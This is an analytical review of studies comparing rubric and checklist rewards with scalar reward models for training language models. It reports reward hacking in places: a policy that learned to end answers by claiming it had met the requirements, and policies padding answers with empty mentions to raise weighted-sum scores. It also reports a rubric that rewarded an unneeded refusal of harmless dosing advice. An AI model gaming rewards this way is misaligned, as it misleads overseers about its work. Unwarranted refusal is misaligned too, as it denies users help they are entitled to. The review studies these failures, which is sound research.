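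On FollowBench, checklists helped most with "content" constraints, which narrow what an answer should cover, such as a requirement to consider inflation when answering how economic data might affect the US Federal Reserve's decision. The untrained policy scored 60.0 on these constraints, Skywork's policy 52.8 and the checklist policy 66.4. The researchers suggest that checklists train a policy to attend to the whole instruction. But when they left out the program checks, the score on content constraints fell to 55.2, even though the programs check things like punctuation and keywords. It is hard to see why removing such checks would lower the score so much, so results for a single type of constraint may be quite noisy.

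In general chat, Skywork beat checklists on all four scores. It led by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval and by 4.4 after adjusting for length, so longer answers may explain about half of the lead. ArmoRM also beat checklists on both AlpacaEval scores, but by smaller margins.

An example from the checklist study may help explain the split. A user asked for a sentence with the word "dense", and both responses were acceptable sentences about forests. The checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0. The researchers see this as a sign that reward models are too sensitive to wording. But when both answers do what the user asked, wording may decide which one a reader prefers. A checklist barely separates such pairs, and the 40% filter would probably discard them.

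Skywork also predicted preferences better than checklists on RewardBench, scoring 89.9 to 80.7 on the difficult chat questions, 98.1 to 88.5 on reasoning and 93.0 to 71.4 on safety. The researchers warn that checklists are no substitute for safety training. These scores don't contradict the FollowBench result, because a reward model's benchmark accuracy may not predict how well a policy trained with it performs.

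The title's claim therefore holds for instructions with several constraints but not for general chat, at least when the scalar reward model is Skywork. Both scalar models date from 2024, and the comparison covers a single 7-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO, so the results can't support a claim about reward models in general or about training in which the policy keeps generating new responses to be scored.

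### What differed besides the checklist

The checklist reward had several advantages over the scalar models that were unrelated to splitting a score into parts. Its judge was 2.7 times the size of Skywork and nine times the size of ArmoRM. A checklist of five items gives 125 sampled scores per response, while a scalar reward model makes one pass. The checklist writer was also given sample answers to each instruction.

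Access to a larger model was not enough by itself. Training the policy to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's answers lowered its Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 32.6. A large model could still be a better judge than a small one, however.

Program checks also contributed. On FollowBench, the policy scored 73.8 with only the judge, 73.6 with only programs, and 75.3 with both. Programs alone produced more than half of the total gain over the untrained policy. But for Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, adding program checks lowered the score from 55.3 to 51.7. Training that model to imitate the responses in WildChat raised its score to 55.8, which is higher than either checklist result.

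The rule for keeping pairs probably mattered less. The researchers selected pairs either by their largest gap on a single item or by the gap in overall score. The choice made almost no difference unless they discarded most of the data, and discarding 90% of the pairs hurt both methods badly.

ArmoRM also isn't a pure example of a single preference score, because it scores several attributes separately and combines them with learned weights. Of the two models, only Skywork gives a single undivided score. The policy trained with ArmoRM did slightly better than the one trained with Skywork on InFoBench and FollowBench, and worse on chat. Scoring attributes separately might favour instruction following, but the two reward models also differ in size, base model and training data.

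Comparing checklists with the holistic judge removes some of these differences. Both use the same model and the same number of samples per question, so judge size can't explain why checklists did better on every benchmark. The checklist version without program checks is the closer comparison, and it still beat the holistic judge on FollowBench, 73.8 to 70.3. That gap combines the effects of a written checklist, separate scoring, and the extra judging from sampling 25 scores for every item. Isolating the effect of separate scoring would have required a whole-rubric score from the same judge.

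The holistic judge was also a weaker baseline than a strong scalar reward would be. The policy trained with it did worse than the untrained policy on six of the seven scores in the table.

The NeurIPS version adds that checklist feedback also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, using responses those models had not written. The benefit is therefore not limited to Qwen models.

### Later DPO studies reuse the same Skywork scores

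Several later papers also report that rubrics beat Skywork, but they don't test Skywork again. Xu and colleagues compare Rubric-ARM with Skywork using scores copied from the checklist study. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), which trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge responses with them, does the same in its DPO comparison. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which learns its rubrics from preference data, lists the same four Skywork scores for chat.

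| Reward used to choose pairs | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork 27B | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Auto-Rubric | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 53.5 | 54.3 | 49.1 | 45.7 |

Skywork still has the highest unadjusted score on Arena-Hard, and it beats Auto-Rubric on unadjusted AlpacaEval. The rubrics' largest leads over Skywork on Arena-Hard are in the style-adjusted scores.

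*Auto-Rubric* notes that Skywork's Arena-Hard score drops by 4.8 points after this adjustment, and suggests that the Skywork policy relies on long answers. But the untrained policy drops by 8.5 points, so Skywork's improvement over it grows from 3.8 points to 7.5, whereas we would expect the improvement to shrink if it came from style.

Comparing new results with copied ones is also a problem. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) evaluated the same untrained Qwen model on Arena-Hard and got 53.1 with the style adjustment, about 10 points above the checklist study's 42.8. Their unadjusted score, 52.9, was close to the checklist study's. The adjusted scores evidently depend on how a team runs the evaluation, so a lead of four to seven points over a copied score could come entirely from differences in how the evaluations were run.

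### On-policy comparisons

On-policy training, such as GRPO, is a harder test of a reward than DPO on a fixed set of responses, because the reward has to rank new responses as the policy changes. Few studies use on-policy training to compare a rubric reward with a scalar reward model.

Most recent papers compare rubric methods only with one another. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares against three groups of competing methods and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trains three policies with GRPO, but neither comparison includes a scalar reward model. Liu and Wang's DPO and GRPO experiments don't include one either.

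*RUBRIC-ARROW* compares its own reward with a Skywork model and other judges by using each to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Its judge scores one response at a time against each criterion, so its reward is close to a factored rubric reward. RIFL, in the table below, is another trained rubric reward. The table's average gives IFEval and AlpacaEval equal weight.

| Reward used with GRPO | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Average |
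|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 56.1 |
| RIFL | 78.6 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| Skywork | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW, before reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 65.4 |

The best rubric reward beat Skywork by 2.4 points on average, but Skywork beat RIFL by 1.1 and nearly matched the simpler version of RUBRIC-ARROW. The choice of rubric reward therefore mattered more than the choice between a rubric and a scalar model. Skywork also raised the IFEval score slightly here but lowered it in the checklist study's DPO runs, so scalar rewards do not always damage instruction following. The paper cites the 2024 Skywork release, so the comparison is with the older generation.

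In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment at Alibaba. They trained a 235-billion-parameter policy three times from the same starting point and on the same data, changing only the reward.

Their main rubric reward, OpenRS, compares each response with another from the same group. The judge first lists how the two differ, then writes criteria suited to those differences and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. The reward is the weighted average of these scores, plus or minus points for requirements that a program can check. A second version scores responses one at a time, which is closer to the factored rewards in most other studies.

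IFEval and IFScale test instruction following, EQ-Bench tests emotional understanding, JudgeMark tests how well a model grades writing, and Chinese SimpleQA tests factual knowledge.

| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | OpenRS, one response at a time | OpenRS, comparing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
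| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The full system beat the scalar reward by 2.9 points on average, mostly because of JudgeMark. Without JudgeMark, the averages are 74.6 for the scalar reward, 74.4 for the version that scores one response at a time and 75.6 for the full system. Scoring criteria separately, without comparing responses, was therefore no better than the scalar reward when JudgeMark is excluded. The scalar reward also had the best score on EQ-Bench.

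Jia and colleagues don't name the scalar reward model, so readers can't tell how strong it was. Their comparison also omits the policy's scores before training. Their judge had 235 billion parameters and needed 128 processors. They conclude that pairwise comparison and external aggregation are key to a good training signal. The evidence is stronger for pairwise comparison, which improved the average by 1.9 points, than for external aggregation, because no run had the same judge make a single overall comparison.

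### How much can one rubric reward vary?

The gaps between rubric and scalar rewards are small compared with the gap between two studies of the same rubric reward. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and Rubric-ARM, and its score on the strictest IFEval measure rose from 72.5 to 76.2. Liu and Wang trained the same policy with the same reward model and algorithm, and the score fell from 72.1 to 63.4. In their run, the policy learned to end some answers by claiming it had met the requirements, and its unadjusted Arena-Hard score rose by 9.1 points.

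The two final scores differ by 12.8 points, which is larger than any gap between a rubric and a scalar reward on IFEval in this section. A single run of each reward is therefore weak evidence, especially when one leads by only two or three points.

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, trained Bradley-Terry models and rubric-writing judges on the same preference data, starting from the same Qwen3 models. They then used each reward to pick the best of eight responses. The rubric judge did better in 18 of 20 comparisons across two sizes of reward model, two models writing the responses and five measures.

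The size of the advantage depended on which model wrote the responses. With responses from Qwen3-4B, the smaller rubric judge's picks won 20.0% of the time on AlpacaEval, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley-Terry model's picks and 14.2% for random picks. With responses from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, both rewards' picks won 59.9% of the time. The judge in this experiment writes out its reasoning and chooses how to balance the criteria, so its advantage is evidence for that combination and doesn't show that adding up separate verdicts would help. Jian and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO, but the scalar reward there was an off-the-shelf Skywork model with different training data.

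### The missing comparison with current reward models

Neither of the on-policy comparisons with full results above names a current scalar reward model, such as Skywork-Reward-V2. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) did train policies with several of these models, and in one setting the 1-billion-parameter version produced a better policy than a more accurate 8-billion-parameter one.

Benchmark results suggest that how rubrics compare with a strong scalar model may depend on the task. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports an average of 90.3 for a Skywork model on three reward-model benchmarks, compared with 87.2 for a judge using the paper's learned rubrics and 87.0 for the same judge without them. On precise instruction following, the rubric judge scored 81.9 and Skywork scored 64.1. On safety in RewardBench 2, Skywork scored 96.7 and the rubric judge scored 72.4. The pattern is similar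 to the one in the checklist study, with rubrics doing better on explicit requirements and the scalar model doing better on a broader mix of tasks, though none of these scores come from training a policy.

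## What written criteria add when the judge is the same

The value of written criteria is easiest to measure by keeping one judge throughout and changing only whether it sees a rubric.

### The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction tuning, for 300 steps with GRPO. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. For their most detailed comparison, they set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others. The runs differed only in what the judge saw, except for one that used no judge and trained the model to imitate expert answers.

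| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Holistic judge | 23.9% |
| Holistic judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Whole-rubric score, rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Whole-rubric score, physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Whole-rubric score, rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Because all three rubric runs use whole-rubric scores, the table measures the value of having criteria, not of scoring them separately.

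The best rubric run scored 12.0 points higher than the holistic judge. Showing the judge a reference answer gained 7.8 of those points, so turning the reference into a list of criteria added the other 4.2.

The rubric written without a reference answer beat the judge that had one by only 0.3 points, yet the paper states that even its weakest rubric run "significantly surpasses" that judge. It gives no error margins for these scores, and a 0.3-point gap could easily be noise. If the scores of individual conversations had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, the average over 1,000 conversations would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. Two runs that seem to share the same policy, training prompts and rubric writer also differ by 1.3 points, at 35.9% and 37.2%.

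A tie would still be useful, because it would mean that a rubric written from the prompt alone can replace a reference answer, which many prompts don't have.

The headline figure has changed between versions. In an earlier abstract, Gunjal and colleagues reported a relative gain of up to 28% over a holistic judge on the 1,000 conversations. The version published at ICLR 2026 keeps the October 2025 revision's 31% gain on HealthBench, along with a 7% gain on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The table above implies a relative gain of 50%, but those policies trained on HealthBench conversations, while the headline policy trained on about 20,000 other medical questions. None of these figures shows whether rubrics beat a scalar reward model, because the researchers didn't train a policy with one.

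### Does the rubric's writer supply the improvement?

OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model than the judge, wrote the best rubrics, so the judge may have benefited from o3-mini's knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues checked this by having six models write rubrics without reference answers.

| Rubric writer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
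| Qwen 7B | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 31.1% |

When GPT-4o-mini both wrote the criteria and applied them, the trained policy scored 8.8 points higher than when GPT-4o-mini acted as a holistic judge. Small differences between the two training sets are unlikely to explain such a large gap. This is the paper's best evidence that written criteria help even when they bring in no outside knowledge.

Part of the gain may come from extra reasoning. The prompts tell both judges to begin their reply with the rating, so neither reasons in writing first. But a model that writes a rubric has already worked out what a good answer needs, a step the holistic judge doesn't have. A holistic judge that reasoned before rating would be a fairer baseline. In the C2 experiment, where both judges reasoned, the system with rubrics was still 3 to 4 points more accurate.

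HealthBench might also favour policies trained with rubrics, since it awards points for meeting criteria. If that were the main cause of the gain, the physicians' rubrics should have worked best, because they come from the same benchmark, but they did slightly worse than the rubrics o3-mini wrote from reference answers. The much smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has no rubrics, also suggests that the benefit isn't only due to format.

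### Do weak judges benefit most?

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with four different judges, using synthetic medical data. The table gives the resulting scores, which aren't directly comparable with those above.

| Judge | Holistic judge | Whole-rubric score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
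| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

They conclude that rubrics help small judges most and make the choice of judge matter less. Both conclusions depend on the smallest judge, which has 7 billion parameters. The next smallest gained almost nothing, while GPT-4o-mini gained 2.6 points. Across all the judges, the range of scores is 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without them. Excluding the smallest judge, the range is still 2.9 points with rubrics but only 0.5 without them.

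A test of the judges alone gives the claim more support. The researchers took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model make each one worse, for example by removing a safety warning. They checked whether a judge scored the original higher. Rubrics improved accuracy for judges of every size, and the smaller ones gained most. But the test may favor rubrics. If the rubric's writer worked from the approved answer, the rubric would list some of the content missing from the worse version.

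### A stronger judge narrows the gap

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *AMARIS* with a stronger judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. At each training step, language models analyse the policy's latest responses, look up records of earlier problems, and revise the rubric by adding, removing, rewording or reweighting criteria. The judge gives a verdict on every criterion in a single call, and the reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts. This is a factored rubric reward, unlike the rewards in the rubric runs in the tables above.

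The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for up to 400 steps. One holistic judge received only the general training goal, the prompt and the response. Another also received a reference answer if one existed. The "frozen" rubric below is a single list for all prompts, written at the start of training and never revised. IFBench is a harder test of instruction following, and the last two benchmarks test writing.

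| Benchmark | Untrained | Holistic judge | Holistic judge with reference | Frozen rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.0 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 38.9 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench | 22.7 | 32.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| IFEval | 77.3 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 86.7 |
| IFBench | 28.2 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| WritingBench | 45.2 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
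| Creative Writing v3 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 41.8 |

The revised rubric beat the holistic judge with a reference answer on every benchmark, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence for breaking the evaluation into explicit criteria. But the holistic judge had neither the criteria nor the separate scoring, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also lacked the revisions, which relied on a still stronger model, GPT-5.1, to analyze summaries of the policy's mistakes.

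The frozen rubric scores criteria separately but is never revised, and it beats the holistic judge with a reference by only 0.4 points on average. On GPQA-Diamond it did slightly worse than that judge. Frozen rubrics written for each prompt led by 0.3 to 1.3 points. When Wu and colleagues evaluated the same trained policies five times, the scores had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the benchmark, so many of these leads could be noise. Differences between training runs would add more noise.

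A holistic judge with no reference answer still produced a policy that scored higher than Wu and colleagues' figures for *Rubrics as Rewards* in both fields that method was built for, with 38.2 to 37.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 32.6 to 31.2 on HealthBench. The judges in those runs may have differed, so this doesn't show that criteria were harmful. But it suggests that GPT-4o-mini's 23.9% reflects the weakness of one baseline more than a weakness of holistic judges in general.

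Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B as the policy. Its HealthBench score rose from 37.0 to 59.6 with the plain holistic judge, to 60.7 with the reference answer, and to 62.9 with the revised shared rubric. The plain judge, which had no written criteria, therefore produced nearly nine tenths of the gain seen with the rubric. The repeat had no frozen rubric, so it can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of revising them either.

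### What the criteria ask for

Another run from *AMARIS* changes only the criteria. Wu and colleagues took the final rubric from training and used it, without further revision, to train a new policy from the start. They kept the same judge and scoring rule as for the original frozen rubric.

The final rubric beat the original frozen rubric on all seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 2.8 points and 1.5 on average. Continuing to revise the rubric during training added at most another 0.4 points. Improving the criteria raised scores by more than the original rubric's lead over a holistic judge with a reference answer.

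One of the study's examples shows how much the wording and weights can matter. A user had missed a dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and asked whether to double the next one. One response refused to advise and referred the user to a doctor or pharmacist. Another said to take the missed dose on remembering it, unless the next was nearly due, and never to double it. It also listed symptoms that need medical care.

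The original rubric gave 1.00 point for avoiding harmful advice, 1.00 for not changing a dose without enough context, 0.75 for recommending a professional, 0.50 for cautious language and 0.75 for practical next steps. The refusal misses only the last item, so it earns 3.25 out of 4.00. A lenient judge gives the useful answer all 4.00, but a strict judge might count its advice as a dosing change and give it 3.00, less than the refusal.

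The revised rubric explicitly allows common, low-risk guidance. It cuts the points for recommending a professional to 0.40 and for caution to 0.25, adds 0.90 for standard guidance with warning signs, and deducts 0.75 for refusing a harmless question without good reason. The refusal now scores 1.90 and the useful answer 4.30. Both rubrics produce separate verdicts and a weighted sum, but only the revised one reliably scores the better answer higher.

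The fixed generic list in *Rubrics as Rewards* also shows that scoring criteria separately can't make up for uninformative criteria. A judge asked to rate overall quality would probably consider the list's four items, such as accuracy and concision, anyway. Gunjal and colleagues say the list performs poorly because it does not cover each prompt's requirements and common mistakes.

The same paper also tested the prompt-specific rubrics with parts removed. The full rubric gave a score of 37.2%, and the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the labels for each criterion's importance raised the score to 38.8%. The additional criteria may therefore have helped, but there is no sign that the importance labels did.

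### When a checklist misleads the judge

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ratings costs less than a training run, so researchers can test far more combinations of judge and rubric this way. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested eight judges, ranging from models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The judges compared 885 pairs of responses and rated 250 single responses from 1 to 5.

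GPT-4o wrote six kinds of checklist that differed in length, detail and how they were written. A judge with a checklist marked every item yes, no or not applicable, then made its own overall decision. A judge without one reasoned in writing before deciding, so it is a stronger baseline than the holistic judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

When comparing pairs of responses, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. For the other two, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, at least one kind of checklist was worse than none. The results were less favourable to checklists when judges rated single responses, which is closer to what a reward for GRPO has to do. In that setting, for at least seven of the eight judges, some checklists improved agreement with people and others reduced it. No kind of checklist was best for every judge.

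Furuhashi and colleagues then tried using checklists only when a judge seemed unsure, which they measured by how much its answers varied over ten runs without a checklist. For pairs of responses, this made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, including all six for GPT-4o. For single responses, it made no significant difference in any of the 48.

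Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklists helped small judges only slightly when comparing pairs of responses, while small judges gained more from rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They suggest that judges may already consider most of what the checklists contain. The results could also differ because the best rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* drew on reference answers and its judges had no chance to reason before scoring.

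A checklist can move a judge's score away from the human rating. In one example, the task was to identify the programming language of a short piece of code. People gave the response 5 out of 5, and so did Qwen2.5-7B without a checklist. Its score fell when it used a checklist that covered whether the response recognised a particular function and the syntax style as typical of C, although the task didn't require an explanation.

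Furuhashi and colleagues looked for such items by taking checklists that had made Qwen2.5-7B's ratings less accurate and removing one item at a time. Removing an item improved agreement with people in about 40% of cases, usually only slightly. They then read 204 of the most harmful items and found that 87% were reasonable things to ask. A criterion can therefore be valid and still lead a judge to give it the wrong weight.

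The human ratings may also contain errors. The experts who rated the single responses agreed only moderately with one another, with correlations of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. Some items that seemed to mislead the judge may have pointed to real flaws that the experts missed.

### Criteria or the form of the score?

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RewardVerse*, examined judges of AI-generated video that give most videos nearly the same score, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can process video, with and without a rubric and with two scoring methods.

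In one method, the model writes a rating from 1 to 5. In the other, software averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model gives a 60% chance to 4 and a 40% chance to 5, the score is 4.4. The test used 240 rated videos and 240 pairs. The last column below counts a tied pair as half correct.

| Rubric | Form of score | Standard deviation of scores | Pairs without a tie | Accuracy |
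|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Written number | 0.20 | 58 | 60% |
| Yes | Written number | 0.28 | 76 | 58% |
| No | Average from probabilities | 0.26 | 239 | 79% |
| Yes | Average from probabilities | 0.47 | 240 | 75% |

Changing the form of the score removed almost all the ties and raised accuracy by 18 to 19 points. Adding a rubric spread the scores out, which Tang and colleagues present as its main benefit, but did not make the judge better at picking the preferred video. Accuracy fell slightly with both forms of score, though with 240 pairs, drops of this size could be chance.

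The rubric rows also differ in that the model scores each theme in the rubric separately, and a formula takes the weighted average of the scores. The design therefore tests the criteria and separate scoring together.

A small side experiment kept the rubric fixed but replaced the single overall score with a score for each theme. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.37, but the experiment used only 30 videos, and software couldn't read about half of the judge's outputs. That is too little evidence to favour either method.

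The rubric helped a stronger judge more. On about 1,000 videos, scores from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a correlation of 0.49 with human ratings without a rubric and 0.59 with one. Again, the rubric came with separate scores for each theme. The much smaller Qwen model became no more accurate, which is evidence against the idea that weak judges benefit most.

Training changed the results for the Qwen model. Tang and colleagues trained it on 480 preference pairs, with and without rubrics, and measured how well its scores correlated with human ratings across 16 aspects of video quality. Training without a rubric raised the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.44. Training with a fixed rubric for each aspect raised it to 0.46, hardly better than training without one. The full system, which also learned to write a new rubric for each prompt, reached 0.53.

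The prompt-specific rubrics worked only because the model had first been trained to score with fixed ones. When Tang and colleagues skipped that stage, the correlation was 0.43, slightly lower than for the model trained without a rubric.

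## Combining the verdicts: sums, joint conditions, whole readings and learned weights

The most direct test of separate scoring holds the criteria, judge and policy fixed and changes only how the criteria are turned into a reward. The ordinary weighted sum did worst in the most thorough such test.

### One medical rubric, four rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical prompts whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria. Each reward had three training runs with different random seeds. Doubao-mini judged responses during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro evaluated the finished policies.

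The evaluation produced two scores. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness measures whether a response gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. It uses HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training.

The first reward was the usual weighted sum. For the second, a language model sorted the criteria into two to five groups without rewording them, and the judge passed a group only if the response met every criterion in it. The third was a score from 1 to 10 for the whole rubric. The fourth was the study's own method, ProRubric, which rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole group.

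For a prompt from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups, covering emergency care, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it includes.

The table gives the averages for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
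|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole-rubric score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

All four rewards raised coverage and lowered appropriateness. The weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half and raised coverage the least, even though coverage is itself a weighted sum of separate verdicts.

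The weighted sum and the whole-rubric score use the same judge and criteria, so the comparison between them matters most here. Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 10.7 points relative to training with the whole-rubric score. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, the gap was 18.1 points (29.5 against 47.6), and the untrained model scored 62.5. Gunjal and colleagues also found that the whole-rubric score did better overall, and they note that it avoids tuning the weights by hand.

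How much the scores drop after training depends on the evaluator. Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge, scored the untrained policy at 78.0, the weighted-sum policy at 69.8 and the whole-rubric policy at 77.8. GPT-5.6-luna gave the same policies 33.7, 14.4 and 21.6. All three evaluators ranked the weighted sum last among the four rewards.

The grouped reward has the judge read a group of criteria together and return one verdict for the whole group. Its advantage over the sum could therefore come from reading related criteria together, not from requiring all of them to be met. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did about as well, scoring 36.3 on appropriateness. So the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing groups are best, only that the better rewards avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores.

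### How easy criteria make up for hard ones

The study's explanation is compensation, meaning that in a weighted sum, points from one criterion can replace points lost on another. This is how the answer without a safe dose won in the sodium bicarbonate example. A policy can add a reminder about fluids to almost any answer about a fever, but deciding whether the baby needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that the policy may not have. If both criteria carry the same weight, adding reminders is the easier way to raise the reward.

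Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's response meets criterion i. Under a weighted sum, a small increase in pᵢ raises the expected reward in proportion to that criterion's share of the total weight, whatever else the response contains. With grouped criteria, the rate is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / W) × ∏ pⱼ

where Wₖ is the weight of the group that contains criterion i, W is the weight of the whole rubric, and the product covers the other criteria in the group. The formula assumes that the response meets each criterion independently.

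Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria in two groups of three, and training raises the chance of a reminder about fluids from 0.5 to 0.9. If the reward is the weighted sum of the criteria, this adds 0.4/6, or 0.067, to the expected reward. Now suppose each group instead earns half the reward, and only when all three of its criteria are met. The reminder's group also contains the emergency decision and a third criterion that the policy meets 90% of the time. If the three criteria are met independently, the same change adds 0.036 when the policy gets the emergency decision right 20% of the time, and 0.144 when it gets the decision right 80% of the time.

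The formula also implies that when a policy almost never meets one criterion in a group, improving on the others adds almost nothing to its reward. The researchers merged all of ProRubric's groups into one yes/no condition, and in about two thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compares, every response received the same reward. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5.

Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each reward changed, on a 100-point scale.

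| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped | Whole-rubric score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer can drop its key recommendation, mention one extra item and still end up with a much higher score. The other rewards remove most of the gain from empty mentions. But none of them falls much when the key recommendation is missing, so they discourage padding more than leaving out the recommendation.

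### Length, weights and a missing criterion

Policies trained on the weighted sum wrote answers about four times as long as the untrained model's, which could plausibly explain their low appropriateness scores. Halving the response limit shortened the answers by 42%, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1, and coverage fell to 30.4. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

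Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicate and formatting criteria, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness (25.3) and coverage (32.0) stayed about the same.

They also tried a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model.

| Strength of KL penalty | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
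|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

The study concludes that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning, which is a fair description of the weighted sum. But with ProRubric, a penalty of 0.01 kept coverage 3.9 points above the untrained model's while appropriateness fell by only 6.1, the best compromise in the table.

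Plain imitation did better still in medicine. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to copy the rubric dataset's example responses, each the best of six by rubric score. It then scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and roughly matched ProRubric on HealthBench. Picking the best of a few responses by rubric score therefore did not cause the damage that 300 steps of reinforcement learning did. Imitation did worse outside medicine, and it lowered the larger model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12.0 points.

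The combination rule may not fully explain the weighted sum's low appropriateness score. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as high as with grouping. Under whole-rubric scoring, the same addition raised appropriateness from 36.7 to 44.1.

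The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method, because it requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. But its effect shows that the original rubrics left out something important. Researchers at Scale AI, who had seen a similar reversal, attributed it to incomplete rubrics. These results suggest that both explanations are partly right.

### Science, conversation and writing

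For each of the other subjects, the study used 200 prompts and four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful or repeated material. The table shows the change in scores relative to the untrained 4-billion-parameter model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Conversation | −7.1 | −0.3 |
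| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

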